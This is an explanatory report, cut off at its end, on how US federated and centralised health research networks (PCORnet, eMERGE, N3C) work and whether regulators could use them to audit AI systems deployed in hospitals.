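# Auditing AI systems through federated research networks: the record of PCORnet, eMERGE and N3C

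## What is a federated research network, and what would it mean to audit AI with one?

A federated research network is a group of organisations, usually hospital systems, that each keep their own patient records, run the same query on them and share only the results. For example, a researcher who wants to know how often a drug causes bleeding sends a small program to every member. Each member runs it on its own machines, and a central office adds up the results. The United States has several of these networks, and researchers and federal agencies have used them for more than a decade to study drug safety, chronic disease and, later, COVID-19.

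Hospitals now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans and to predict which patients will get worse. A regulator or other outside auditor might be able to check those systems the same way, by sending one question about the AI to many hospitals and collecting only totals. Whether this is possible depends partly on what such a network can compute and partly on what laws, contracts and ethics committees permit an outsider to ask. Nearly all the evidence on both comes from US health care, so applying it to other countries and industries requires caution.

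### From a patient's record to a count

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital or clinic's computer record of a patient's care, including diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, procedures and doctors' notes. Staff write it to treat people and bill for the treatment, and researchers who use it later inherit its gaps. Ghildayal, Nagavedu and colleagues (2024) list several in *Public Health Surveillance in Electronic Health Records*: data are often missing, free-text notes are hard to convert into fields that a computer can search, and American patients often go to several institutions whose systems do not connect.

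An analyst at one hospital can use the hospital's own database to find out how many patients over 65 took drug X and then bled. Asking the same question across fifty hospitals would take something like fifty versions of it, because each hospital arranges its records in its own way. Networks solve this with a common data model, an agreed set of tables and codes into which every site (an organisation that holds data and takes part) converts its records. *PCORsearch* (Herman, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model used by PCORnet, the National Patient-Centered Clinical Research Network, as implemented at Ohio State University, one of its sites. The model has separate tables for demographic facts, visits, diagnoses, procedures and laboratory results, with standard codes for diseases and drugs. At Ohio State, the 13 tables relevant to searching hold over 700 million records.

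An arbitrary patient number links the tables, so a program can answer the question by counting the patient numbers with a birth date more than 65 years ago, a prescription for drug X, and a diagnosis code for bleeding dated after that prescription. A set of rules like this, or a model that does the same job, for finding patients with a given condition is called a computable phenotype. The count depends on how the condition is defined, so somebody has to decide before the program goes out whether a nosebleed counts as bleeding.

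The coordinating centre writes and sends out the queries and combines the answers. The Sentinel Coordinating Center (2015), which runs such a network for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, breaks the process into six steps. A user writes and submits the program; the sites retrieve it; they review it and then run it on their local data; they review the results before releasing them; they return the results over a secure network; and the centre adds them together. The sites control both the use and the transfer of their data throughout.

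The sites normally send back an aggregate result, which is a count or statistic about a group, without any individual's record. Patient-level data have a separate record for each person, even if someone has removed the names.

Suppose three hospitals answer the question about drug X (the numbers are invented). The first has 4,000 patients over 65 who took it, of whom 120 bled. The second has 2,500, of whom 60 bled. The third has 300 and reports that "fewer than 11" bled. Sites withhold counts below a set number, a practice called small-cell suppression, because a very small group could reveal who is in it. The coordinating centre therefore knows only that between 180 and 190 of the 6,800 patients bled, or 2.6 to 2.8 per cent. The cut-off varies. *Centralized and Federated Models for the Analysis of Clinical Data* (Li, Romano and colleagues, 2024) reports that PEDSnet, a member network of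 PCORnet, hides counts below 11, while some partners in the international network OHDSI hide only those below 6.

The width of that range hardly matters for a fairly common side effect, but suppression can hide the number the researcher wanted when an error is rare and the hospital is small. A worse problem, which thresholds don't cause, is that a patient's records may be split between hospitals. If a patient gets drug X at the first hospital and arrives bleeding at the second, neither database records both the drug and the bleed, so the total misses the case.

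### Data that stay, data that move

In the federated design, queries are sent to the sites, and the records stay where they are. In a central enclave, sites send copies of their patient-level records to one secure computer system, where researchers log in to work with them. Researchers can take out findings but not the records. A hybrid combines the two designs, typically by running one step of a study locally and pooling individual records for the next.

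The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which US researchers and the National Institutes of Health set up in 2020, pooled its data in a central enclave. Haendel, Chute and colleagues (2021) explain why in *The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C)*. Federated networks can often answer questions that researchers can specify in advance, such as whether a certain illness is associated with a certain laboratory result, but trial-and-error work, such as training a deep learning model, is much simpler when all the data sit in one place. The same distinction applies to audits. An auditor can specify in advance a question about how often a model missed a bleed. Finding out why it missed them usually takes many rounds of looking, and an auditor who holds only totals cannot open the charts behind a surprising one.

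Pooling data requires its own paperwork, most of which is also required whenever patient-level data move. The most detailed records in N3C were a limited data set, which under US privacy law contains no direct identifiers but may keep dates and some geography. A researcher's institution had to sign a data use agreement, a contract specifying who may use the data, for what purpose and on what terms. For patient-level data, the researcher also needed approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on people in the United States.

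N3C is centralised, though people often group it with the federated networks. Li and colleagues describe it as a centralised effort, but also name it among the consortia that open their discussion of federated models. The confusion is understandable because N3C drew on the federated networks' work and accepted records in four common data models, including PCORnet's. But those records went to N3C's enclave. *The N3C governance ecosystem* calls N3C a "centralized data resource" and reports that it holds individual-level data on more than 17 million people.

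PCORnet is harder to classify. PCORnet (2026) counts 78 partner organisations in eight member networks, with records of care for more than 47 million people a year. It is federated when a study needs only counts. For *Preventive Service Usage and New Chronic Disease Diagnoses*, 36 sites ran the same program on the records of about 31 million patients and returned only site-level totals, which the coordinating centre combined. But PCORnet also has protocols for sending patient-level data to the requester, as Ghildayal and colleagues point out, and Barnes, Bajracharya and colleagues (2021), in *The Biomedical Research Hub*, class it among systems whose sites return individual records for central analysis. For many studies, PCORnet is accurately described as a hybrid.

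eMERGE, the Electronic Medical Records and Genomics network, links health records to genetic data. Its investigators write computable phenotypes, and each site applies them to its own records. In a study of drug-resistant staph infections, *Performance of an electronic health record-based phenotype algorithm*, seven institutions did this with records in their own data warehouses. Genetic data, by contrast, are pooled. *eMERGE Phenome-Wide Association Study (PheWAS) identifies clinical associations and pleiotropy* used a combined set of 55,289 samples from nine sites. Li and colleagues classify eMERGE as centralised, which describes the shared genetic data but not the local record searches.

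### What an auditor would ask

An AI audit is a check of an AI system against stated criteria by someone other than its developer or user. The auditor can be a regulator, who may have legal power to demand records; a third party under contract, who gets whatever access the contract provides; or an independent researcher, who generally has to ask for access.

In the drug X example, the hospitals might use software that scores each patient's risk of bleeding before a doctor prescribes the drug. An auditor might set the criterion that no more than 1 per cent of the patients over 65 whom the software scored as low risk should bleed within 90 days, and that the rate should not be much higher for women than for men, or at rural hospitals than at urban ones. Each site would count its low-risk patients and the bleeds among them, split the counts by sex, and send them in. The arithmetic is the same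 as before. The only addition is an output log, a stored record of what the AI system produced, for whom, when, and in which version. Without it, nobody could tell later which patients the software had scored as low risk.

In a federated network, the hospitals that use the AI would also run the auditor's program and review the results before release. The audit would therefore be independent only to the extent that the auditor writes the query and can tell when a site runs it badly or leaves patients out.

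All this concerns deployed AI systems, meaning those in routine use, rather than testing before sale. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, under which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale and need not run a new clinical trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, of which 668 were cleared through 510(k). Of the 305 devices whose makers reported how they collected their test data, 252 relied on retrospective data alone. Only six devices had been tested in a randomised trial.

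A test of that sort can show that one version of the software worked on one set of past cases. After the sale, the developer issues new versions, and hospitals use the product on patients unlike those in the test. Patients also change over the years, so a model's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the code, which engineers call drift. Post-market monitoring means checking a product's safety and performance once it is on the market, and an audit across hospitals would be one form of it.

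### 1,357 devices and three tests

An August 2026 review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), looked for public evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved up to December 5, 2025. It searched for clinical trials in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov and for publications in the medical database PubMed. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from a planned start. (The review's own breakdown counts four of the 34 as retrospective, so the correct number may be closer to 30.) Twelve had posted results. Three had been tested on patient-centred outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital; most of the others had measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar.

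Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and three of the 34 trials. Industry sponsored 32 of the trials. Only nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup of patients, most often by sex or age.

These figures probably understate the testing somewhat. The review found trials mainly through links in the FDA's public summaries, some of which could not be opened. It did not search systematically for unregistered studies and had no access to manufacturers' private ones. It also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI is worse tested than other medical equipment. Still, the number of devices with outcome tests would have to be many times higher than three to change the overall result much. The FDA also does some monitoring that the public cannot see, and it collects reports of harm from manufacturers and others. These reports record that something went wrong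 with a device but not how many patients hospitals used it on, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them. A network of hospitals could in principle supply both the number of harms and the number of patients.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also explain why developers avoid large trials. Studies across many hospitals need shared data standards and outcome definitions, which are rare, and the developer may have replaced the version under test by the time a trial ends. A network looks well suited to these problems, because PCORnet already has shared data standards and Ghildayal and colleagues report that it can return data within weeks.

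An audit of this kind would provide less evidence than a trial, though. Counts from health records can show how often a model was wrong, for which patients and in which version, but they cannot easily show whether patients did better because the hospital used it. Doctors act on the model's warnings, so nobody sees what would have happened without them. If the model flags a patient as at risk of bleeding, the doctor withholds a drug and the patient never bleeds, the record looks just like a false alarm.

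Besides that limit on what the method can compute, the networks' rules limit which hospitals an audit can reach. These networks developed to serve research, their members chose to join, and some let members decide separately on each study. In the distributed network of the NIH Collaboratory, a federal research programme that queries health insurers' and health systems' data, each partner decides whether to join each project. An audit on those terms could be cheap and technically simple and still never reach the hospitals where the AI performs worst, because they would have the most reason to decline.

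## How does PCORnet answer a question without moving the data, and what has it achieved?

PCORnet began as an attempt to use American hospitals' records to compare treatments in ordinary care. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a non-profit research funder that Congress finances through a trust fund, started funding it in 2014. PCORI still funds the eight member networks and the coordinating centre, which Duke University runs with the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Iowa.

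### From a web form to a table of counts

Suppose a team wants to know how many patients over 65 took drug X and then bled. It first fills in a short form at the Front Door, PCORnet's intake office. Staff reply within one business day and discuss the study with the team. If a count would help, they suggest a Data Network Request, which is free. PCORnet generally expects teams making these requests to have an upcoming grant deadline, and it gives priority to questions that matter to patients. Auditors don't usually have grant deadlines, though their questions would probably matter to patients.

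The team then prepares a "table shell", an empty table showing which diagnoses, drugs and age groups it wants counted. The coordinating centre turns the shell into a program that runs on the common data model, usually written in the statistical language SAS, and sends it to sites through a secure portal. Sites that agree to take part run the program and upload their tables, which the centre combines into a report for the team. This typically takes six to eight weeks from when the centre translates the request into code.

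Healthcare Innovation's *PCORnet Reports Illustrate Potential for Behavioral, Pediatric Research* (2025) describes a mental health report that combined counts from 59 sites and covered nearly 29.5 million patients.

In the drug X example, the third hospital hid its small number before sending it. Under PCORnet's data sharing agreement with its sites (PCORnet, 2026), a site instead sends its true counts to the coordinating centre, however small, and the centre masks those below 11 before the requester sees them. The centre can therefore calculate an exact total, but it must be careful about releasing that total because it can reveal a masked count. If the total is 184 and the other two hospitals reported 120 and 60, the hidden number must be 4. An auditor inside the coordinating centre would have the exact figures, while one outside it would get the masked version.

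### How clean and how recent the data are

Every quarter the sites refresh their data and run a standard set of checks on them. Marsolo and Bailey (2025), in *Making Effective Use of Data Infrastructure in PCORnet®*, describe four kinds:

- Conformance: the data follow the format of the common data model, so no field contains a value that the model doesn't allow.
- Completeness: values appear where they should. Each diagnosis code, for example, needs a label for the coding system it comes from.
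- Plausibility: the values make sense. Fewer than 5 per cent of records may have a date in the future.
- Persistence: patients and records don't disappear between refreshes. The number in any table should fall by less than 5 per cent.

Forrest, McTigue and colleagues (2020), in *PCORnet® 2020*, count more than 1,500 assessments within these checks. Some checks are required, and a site that fails one can't answer queries with the new data until it fixes the problem. Others are investigative, so the site has to look into a failure but may stay in the network even if the failure persists. Some failures can't be fixed. An outpatient clinic, for instance, will always seem to be missing hospital stays.

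The checks have improved some of the data. A glucose result, for example, is useless for many purposes without its unit, which may be milligrams per decilitre or millimoles per litre. In late 2019, more than half of the health-record databases in the network failed the check for missing laboratory units. Five years later, about 6 per cent did.

None of this establishes that a diagnosis is correct or that the data are good enough for a particular question. Marsolo and Bailey point out that the general quality of a database doesn't predict the quality of the specific variables a study needs, so studies run further checks of their own. An audit of bleeding-risk software would have to do the same, for instance by checking whether every hospital records bleeds that patients report by telephone.

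The data are also somewhat old by the time anyone queries them. Forrest and colleagues report that in most member networks, the newest reliable records are three months old or less when a site extracts the data. Since the next extract comes three months later, those records could be up to about six months old when a query arrives, and the query itself takes weeks. An auditor could use such data to compare last year's version of a model with this year's, but they would be much less useful for catching a bad software update while it is still harming patients. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the sites refreshed part of their data weekly for a time, so faster monitoring is possible but costs more.

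### Who can refuse

Every organisation that answers queries signs the data sharing agreement with the three institutions that run the coordinating centre. PCORnet's *Getting Started* requires this even for the preliminary counts that help researchers plan a study.

A site that signs the PCORnet agreement "retains discretion over whether it will participate in any Query", and it can withdraw its numbers until the centre reports to the requester. It can also ask the centre to leave out results for individual institutions if readers might recognise the site. Researchers who sign PCORnet's standard data use agreement promise not to try to find out which sites the data came from.

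Keeping sites anonymous in this way does little harm in a drug study, because the drug is the same everywhere, but it seriously restricts an audit of AI. An auditor who finds that the software misses bleeds at one hospital needs to know which hospital it is, if only to ask what the staff there do differently. The agreement can allow this, because each query specifies whether and how the requester will learn the sites' identities, but the sites would have to accept being named before they answered.

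The number of participating sites varies widely. The mental health report had 59, while the study of preventive services and chronic disease had 36. A full study involves much more work than a count, and PCORnet says a typical call for partners in one attracts interest from 10 to 25 sites. PREVENTABLE, a trial of statins in people aged 75 and over, attracted interest from 36, of which 32 agreed to join. A site may lack the right patients or staff, so these figures aren't refusal rates. But an auditor who relied on volunteers could easily end up with a minority of the network.

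Member networks add their own rules. The PaTH Network agreement (2022), which covers several hospital systems and universities in Pennsylvania and nearby states, allows the University of Pittsburgh to collect a single total without any approval, but records of individual cases require explicit approval from each site. An outside researcher needs the consent of two committees and a data use agreement, and may use the data "solely for research purposes". PaTH's sites also promise to take part in PCORnet's research to the fullest extent possible, so a site that declined every query would presumably have to explain why.

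Forrest and colleagues note that shared ethics review is also voluntary. PCORnet encourages the institutions in a multi-site study to rely on one IRB, and a national scheme called SMART IRB provides the arrangements for doing so. Duke's IRB has given blanket approval for the routine administrative queries that Duke sends out, which return only totals and cover matters such as data quality and availability. A recurring audit would benefit from a similar standing approval, if an IRB were willing to treat the audit as equally routine.

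In 2020 a steering committee of 16 made PCORnet's policy decisions. Eleven members represented the member networks, which were more numerous then, two represented the coordinating centre and three represented patients. A PCORI representative attended without a vote. If the balance is still similar, opening PCORnet to auditors would require the agreement of the organisations whose hospitals the auditors wanted to examine.

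### Matching patients without their names

A simple total across hospitals misses patients whose prescription is in one hospital's records and whose bleed is in another's. It can also count people twice if they visit two hospitals, which could have happened in the 2020 query that put PCORnet's population at 80 million.

PCORnet represents each patient with tokens, which are encrypted strings of characters. Software at each site combines identifying information, such as names and dates of birth, and passes it through a one-way function called a hash. The same information always produces the same token, but nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the name. The site makes several tokens from different combinations of information, so records can still match if one field is misspelt. According to PCORnet's *Statement on Protecting Patient Privacy* (2021), the coordinating centre can then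 see that two tokens belong to the same patient but cannot identify the patient.

Researchers also use tokens to connect hospital records with other sources. CHI-RON, a study of adults born with heart defects, included 13 health systems and two health insurers. Its researchers used tokens to find people who appeared in more than one health system and then to add their insurance data. The insurance data helps because a hospital's database mostly covers its own care, while an insurer usually gets a bill for a hospital stay wherever it happens.

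Linking patients this way sacrifices a little privacy. A token describes one person, so the data sharing agreement classifies it as individual-level data, even though it counts as de-identified. The centre also needs some information about each event attached to the token, to tell whether the person who received drug X is also the person who bled. A network that promised to release only totals could not link patients centrally in this way. An auditor would then have to accept missing some of the harm, or persuade the sites to send one line per patient.

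### Two thousand requests and an aspirin trial

In *PCORnet®*, Cohen, Dolor and colleagues (2026) queried 71 health systems and found more than 100 million patients over ten years. The network's annual count rose from about 47 million to more than 50 million by August 2026. PCORnet describes these patients as broadly representative of the US population by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but they are people with access to health care, so those who rarely see a doctor are largely missing.

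The network also publishes a running count of its output. Comparing the progress report of PCORnet (2025) from November 2025 with that of PCORnet (2026) from August 2026 gives the following:

| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funded studies since 2015 | 319 | 336 |
| Funding for those studies | $1.13 billion | $1.32 billion |
| Publications | 1,041 | 1,144 |
| National-scale "PCORnet Studies" | 60 | 72 |
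| Front Door requests since November 2018 | 1,566 | 2,039 |

The partners report the study and funding figures themselves, and the totals include any research that used the network's data or services. The 72 PCORnet Studies are a better measure of what the network does as a whole, because each must involve at least two member networks and report its progress to the others. The increase in Front Door requests is partly due to grant rules. According to PCORnet's *Save the date*, applicants for one category of PCORI grants must contact the Front Door.

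PCORnet's best-known study is ADAPTABLE, a trial of aspirin for people with established cardiovascular disease. Doctors have long given these patients aspirin to prevent heart attacks and strokes but disagreed about the dose. In *A conversation with W. Schuyler Jones*, one of the trial's leaders recalls that PCORI wanted a relatively straightforward first question for its new network. Researchers had been asking about the dose for about 20 years but had been unable to run a large enough study.

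Sites used a computable phenotype to find eligible patients in their records. The query used no names, but each health system held the key to identify and invite its own patients. Those who wanted to take part consented online, and a computer randomly assigned them to 81 or 325 milligrams of aspirin a day. They never had to visit a clinic for the study. *Streamlining the institutional review board process in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* reports that the researchers tracked outcomes and safety partly with data in the common data model. According to *Effectiveness and Safety of Enteric-Coated vs Uncoated Aspirin*, 40 centres and one private health insurer took part, and enrolment ran from April 2016 to June 2020.

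The main results, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021, covered 15,076 patients. About 7.3 per cent of those assigned to the low dose died or went to hospital with a heart attack or stroke, compared with 7.5 per cent of those assigned to the high dose, a difference well within what chance could produce. About 0.6 per cent of each group had major bleeding. However, about 42 per cent of the high-dose group switched to the low dose during the trial, while 7 per cent of the low-dose group switched to the high dose. Switching on that scale would hide part of any real difference between the doses.

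The trial also tested whether the network's routine records could replace much of the usual work of a clinical trial. They mostly could, with some adjustments. The researchers had planned to use the principal diagnosis of each hospital stay in some analyses, but had to change the protocol because too many sites didn't record it.

In *How PCORnet® Could Advance Postmarket Evidence Generation*, Abbasi, Curtis and Califf (2026), who had all recently served at the FDA, argue that PCORnet and similar networks could run streamlined trials of products already on the market. The same design might work for AI. If hospitals randomly switched a bleeding-risk model on for some patients and off for others, comparing the patients' records could show whether the model helped, which counting its errors cannot do. But that would be an experiment on patients and would need far more consent and cooperation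 than an audit.

### When patient-level data leave the site

PCORnet's standing network has no central database, and patient-level data remain behind each member network's firewall. Many of the studies that the network exists to support pool patient-level data, although PCORnet tells prospective users that the data stay behind the firewalls and that nobody combines them.

Marsolo and Bailey write that when a study is being planned, "answers, not data, are sent back to requestors". For the studies themselves, they describe extracts of patient-level data. The site runs a program that selects the relevant patients, such as everyone with a certain disease or everyone enrolled in a trial, and copies their records. The coordinating centre then passes the copies on to the research team.

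Most analytic queries return totals, but the PCORnet data sharing agreement also covers de-identified individual records, limited data sets and records that identify the patient. Before a site sends a limited data set or identifiable records, the coordinating centre must have signed a data use agreement with the requester, and the site must make sure it has the necessary permissions. The centre may keep what it receives for up to five years after last using it. For RECOVER, a large research programme on long COVID, 37 partners went further and contributed records to a secure central enclave.

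Researchers wanted patient-level data because totals limit what they can analyse after the first result. PRESERVE, a study of 20,100 children with chronic kidney disease at 15 institutions, compared two kinds of blood pressure drug. Doctors choose between these drugs partly according to how ill a child is, so a simple comparison of outcomes would mix the effect of the drug with the effect of the illness. To separate the two, the analysts had to account for factors such as each child's age, kidney function and other treatments over several years of follow-up. They also linked the records to a national registry of kidney failure. Such work takes repeated attempts, and with totals alone each attempt would require sending a new program to all 15 institutions.

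An auditor who is promised only counts would therefore get the service that PCORnet's researchers mainly use to plan their studies. Counts can still be enough. The study of preventive services used only totals, and an auditor could count missed bleeds by sex and by hospital in a similar way. But if rural hospitals had twice as many misses, the auditor would need another query to test each possible explanation, such as older or sicker patients. Splitting the counts by age, sex, illness and hospital at once would soon push many of them below 11.

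PCORnet's experience suggests that an audit programme should decide in advance how it will obtain individual records when totals are not enough. Agreements for sharing records already exist, at least for research, and the sites have used them many times. The programme would mislead the public if it said that data never move and then requested extracts as soon as a result needed explaining.

### What it costs and who pays

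The planning services are free, but studies pay for most of what follows. PCORnet lists start-up fees at each site, payments for each patient who enrols, and the cost of running complex queries and transferring the results. It doesn't publish prices, because they vary between networks. According to Marsolo and Bailey, the cost of data depends on the number of sites, the number of extracts a year and whether the study needs anything outside the common data model.

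That last item could add a lot of work to an audit. Their examples of missing data include lung function tests, ventilator use and flowsheets (the grids where nurses record repeated observations of a patient). A model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate may well depend on those observations. Each site would have to find them in its own record system and convert them before the auditor's program could run, even if the site had kept the model's outputs.

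Taking part requires permanent staff. Each PaTH Network site must employ dedicated informatics staff, refresh its data at least every three months, and appoint a data steward who regularly checks that users' queries match their stated purpose. A site's technical coordinator should respond within two hours when another site reports an operational problem. *PaTH has been awarded for Phase 4 of PCORnet®* (2024) reports that the whole network was awarded $13.5 million over four years, or about $3.4 million a year, for this and its other work.

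Other networks have similar problems. Lang, Smith and colleagues examined 15 research networks and interviewed leaders from eight for a US government report, *Research Data Networks and Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trends and Opportunities* (2021). Even the most mature networks struggled with poor data, a lack of tools for linking sources and the constant effort of maintaining quality. They also found it hard to get insurance claims, especially from Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. In PCORnet, about two in three data contributors could work with linked Medicare or Medicaid data in 2020, but only about half could link to private insurance claims. An audit that depended on later hospital stays would therefore find more of the harm at sites with better data, which might make those sites look worse.

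Speed also varies by step. A count takes weeks, and a list of interested partners takes about four weeks. Researchers then have to negotiate contracts with each site, and the slowest participants can delay the whole study.

The network also depends heavily on PCORI. PCORnet reports that an earlier round of infrastructure funding gave the member networks $61.3 million. In December 2024 PCORI approved another $134 million, which PCORnet says will cover four years. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because the newer round also pays for the coordinating centre. Funding for individual studies comes from more sources. Of the $1.32 billion PCORnet had counted by August 2026, PCORI provided 48 per cent, federal agencies 45 per cent and industry 5 per cent. But PCORI accounts for $172 million of the $184 million added since November 2025.

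The current infrastructure funding should last until about the end of 2028, and Congress has authorised PCORI's trust fund only through 2029. Each site's data sharing agreement renews every January if the site still receives funding to participate. If PCORI stopped paying, the hospitals would keep their records and software, but the contract under which the coordinating centre sends them queries would end.

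## How did N3C work, and what did its 2025 shutdown show?

N3C began pooling hospitals' records in 2020, although PCORnet and other federated networks already existed. The National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), controls the enclave that holds the records. Pooling gave researchers much more freedom than totals alone would have, but it also allowed a single government decision to lock all of them out, as happened in September 2025.

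### Why N3C pooled its records

The founders chose to pool data because pooling suits trial and error, and early in the pandemic nobody knew which symptoms, treatments or test results would matter. Federated networks can also build models that use many facts about a patient at once, but few did at the time. *Privacy-protecting, reliable response data discovery using COVID-19 patient observations* describes a network of 12 health systems and 202 hospitals that could build such models, and presents this as a difference from most other federated networks.

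N3C pooled data quickly once hospitals agreed to it. According to *The N3C governance ecosystem*, it went from an idea to sharing harmonised data in three months. Getting agreement can be much harder. *A Hybrid Architecture (CO-CONNECT) to Facilitate Rapid Discovery and Access to Data* reports that another project, the COVID-19 Data Exchange Platform, struggled to get ethical approval for moving records. The platform offered both federated queries and central analysis, but had transferred data on only 350 patients when the paper appeared.

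N3C's sites sent the records of each patient with confirmed or suspected COVID-19 and of two similar patients without it. They also sent two years of earlier medical history, according to *Immune Priming and the Risk of COVID-19*. N3C allowed only research related to COVID-19, so an audit of bleeding-risk software would have fallen outside its purpose. The enclave would also have lacked many of the relevant patients.

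The records arrived in four common data models: PCORnet's, OMOP, i2b2/ACT and TriNetX. N3C's central team converted them all to OMOP, which the international OHDSI network uses. A hospital that already used any of the four could therefore contribute without rebuilding its database. But standardising records loses some detail. Mandel (2025) points out in *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Electronic Health Record Systems* that research networks don't consistently extract the doctor's specialty, the reason for a prescription or the dose.

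Pooling also makes some errors easier to find and repair. Mandel gives the example of hospital stays, for which some health systems create a new record each day and others use one record for the whole stay. A program that counts records as admissions would count a five-day stay five times in one hospital and once in another. An analyst with all the records in one place can see the difference and apply one correction. In a federated network, the analyst would see only a strange total and would have to ask the sites about it.

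Some problems could not be fixed centrally. For example, sites could shift each patient's dates by a modest random amount before sending the record. If all of a patient's dates move together, an auditor can still tell that a bleed came 40 days after a prescription, but cannot reliably tell whether it came before or after the hospital updated its software.

### How researchers get in and results get out

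N3C had separate contracts for contributing data and for using them. A contributing hospital signed a data transfer agreement with NCATS. An institution that only wanted to use the data needed only a data use agreement. Contributors also needed approval from an IRB, either their own or the one at Johns Hopkins University. All but three of more than 230 institutions chose Johns Hopkins, whose IRB waived the need for patients' consent, including parents' consent for children's records.

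Once an institution had signed the data use agreement, a researcher there had to go through several more steps:

1. The researcher registered, accepted a code of conduct, and completed training in research ethics and information security.
2. The researcher submitted a data use request, which described the project and the level of data it needed. A federal data access committee decided whether to approve it.
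3. The researcher analysed the data inside the enclave, using common languages such as R and Python. The system recorded this activity so that others could check it later.
4. To take out a table or figure, the researcher applied to a download committee. It checked that the results did not identify a patient or hospital and that none described fewer than 20 people.
5. A publications committee checked any resulting paper against N3C's policies and the approved request.

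In its guide for returning users, N3C (2026) estimates that export reviews typically take three to seven business days and publication reviews one to two weeks.

The data use request could ask for one of three levels of data:

| Level | Contents | IRB approval for the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Totals, and synthetic records that software generates to resemble real ones | Not required |
| 2 | De-identified records, with shifted dates and only the first three digits of the zip code | Not required in general |
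| 3 | A limited data set, with service dates and full zip codes | Required |

An audit of a deployed AI system would usually need level 3 data, because the auditor has to match each output with the software version in use on the day it was produced. The auditor could see exact counts and individual records inside the enclave, but couldn't normally publish a count below 20 (PCORnet's cut-off is 11).

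N3C also gave each contributing site an anonymous identifier. An auditor could have compared sites but could not have learned which hospitals they were, and the code of conduct forbade trying to find out. PCORnet is less restrictive for auditors in this respect, since its sites can agree to let a requester know who they are.

By September 2023, 75 organisations had contributed data from more than 230 sites. The enclave held records of over 20 million people, more than 8 million of whom had a COVID-19 diagnosis. Over 4,600 researchers had joined, and they had started more than 500 projects and produced more than 195 publications. The number of projects roughly doubled over the next two years, reaching 1,034 by the shutdown. A project is an approved request, which may not lead to a publication, so this figure isn't comparable with PCORnet's count of funded studies.

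### A model that finds long COVID

N3C's best-known product is a computable phenotype for long COVID, the symptoms that persist or appear weeks after an infection. No laboratory test can diagnose long COVID, and American doctors had no specific diagnosis code for it until October 2021. N3C's researchers therefore trained a machine-learning model to recognise likely patients from the rest of their records.

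The first version of the model was trained on patients seen at specialist long COVID clinics (Castro, Gainer and colleagues, 2026, *Characterization and validation of EHR computable phenotypes for Long COVID*). Three sites supplied lists of these patients, 597 of whom were suitable. The model compared them with other COVID-19 patients at the same sites, using 924 features such as age, visit frequency, breathlessness and prescriptions.

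Researchers often measure such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The review *Immunological Mechanisms and Machine Learning Applications in Post-COVID-19 Syndrome* reports an AUROC of 0.92 for all patients, 0.90 for those who had been in hospital with COVID-19 and 0.85 for those who had not.

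The model soon needed rebuilding. At an October seminar held by RECOVER (2024), Emily Pfaff, one of N3C's leaders, explained that people had begun testing at home, so their medical records often didn't show when they were infected. Many had also caught the virus several times, which the original model could not handle. The new version separately scores overlapping 100-day windows of each patient's history. Crosskey, McIntee and Preiss (2025) trained it on 72,745 records, about half of them from patients with long COVID. Drift of this kind would affect auditors as well as developers. If an auditor uses a phenotype to decide which patients had a condition, and the phenotype becomes less accurate, an unchanged AI system can look worse.

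Pfaff described two checks on the model. In the first, a specialist read the charts of only 50 patients, all from one site. The model had found about 90 per cent of the patients with long COVID, and about 70 per cent of those it flagged had the condition. In the second, the researchers ran the model on records from before 2020, when nobody could have had long COVID, so every patient it flagged was a false alarm. They used the false-alarm rate to correct their later results and estimated that 10.4 per cent of N3C's COVID-19 patients had long COVID, compared with 1.2 per cent when counting only patients with the diagnosis code. An auditor could use the second check on other AI systems without reading charts, as long as some group of patients certainly lacks the condition.

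The researchers next tried the model outside N3C, on data from All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health records, survey answers and genetic data from volunteers. At the time of the seminar, it gave researchers access to the health records of more than 287,000 people. Like N3C, All of Us doesn't let individual records leave its secure system, so the team had to move the model into that system. The work began in May 2022. People from N3C, All of Us, RECOVER and PCORnet met every week or two to resolve problems in translating the program.

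*De-black-boxing health AI* (Pfaff, Girvin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a second group reproduced the model's output. This is good evidence that one group can rerun another's health model on separate data, though both databases used the same structure, OMOP. Moving the model to a database with a different structure would have taken more work.

The model could run successfully on new data without being as accurate. Wei, Guardo and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-scale Data Improves Performance of Machine Learning Model for Long COVID Prediction*, cite an AUROC of 0.721 for the N3C model in an earlier release of All of Us data. They trained a new model on the same types of health-record data from 17,256 participants and got 0.736. When they set this model to find 80 per cent of the participants with the long COVID diagnosis code, only about one in 18 of those it flagged had the code.

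These results look much worse than the original 0.92, but the studies used different patients and defined long COVID cases differently. The original model was built to recognise patients who had visited long COVID clinics, while the All of Us studies relied on a diagnosis code that doctors often don't use. Castro and colleagues studied 1,501 RECOVER volunteers who had shared their health records and found the code in the records of only 15 per cent of those with the most symptoms. Some of the All of Us participants who appeared to be false positives therefore probably had long COVID.

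An audit across fifty hospitals would have the same difficulty. If a model seems less accurate at one hospital, it may really work worse there, or the hospital may record the outcome differently. Pooled data make this easier to investigate. *Predictive models of long COVID*, for example, compares N3C sites.

### Two designs and one disease

RECOVER, which NIH launched in 2021, used N3C, PCORnet and PEDSnet (the children's network within PCORnet) to study long COVID. RECOVER might seem like an ideal test of whether pooled or distributed data works better.

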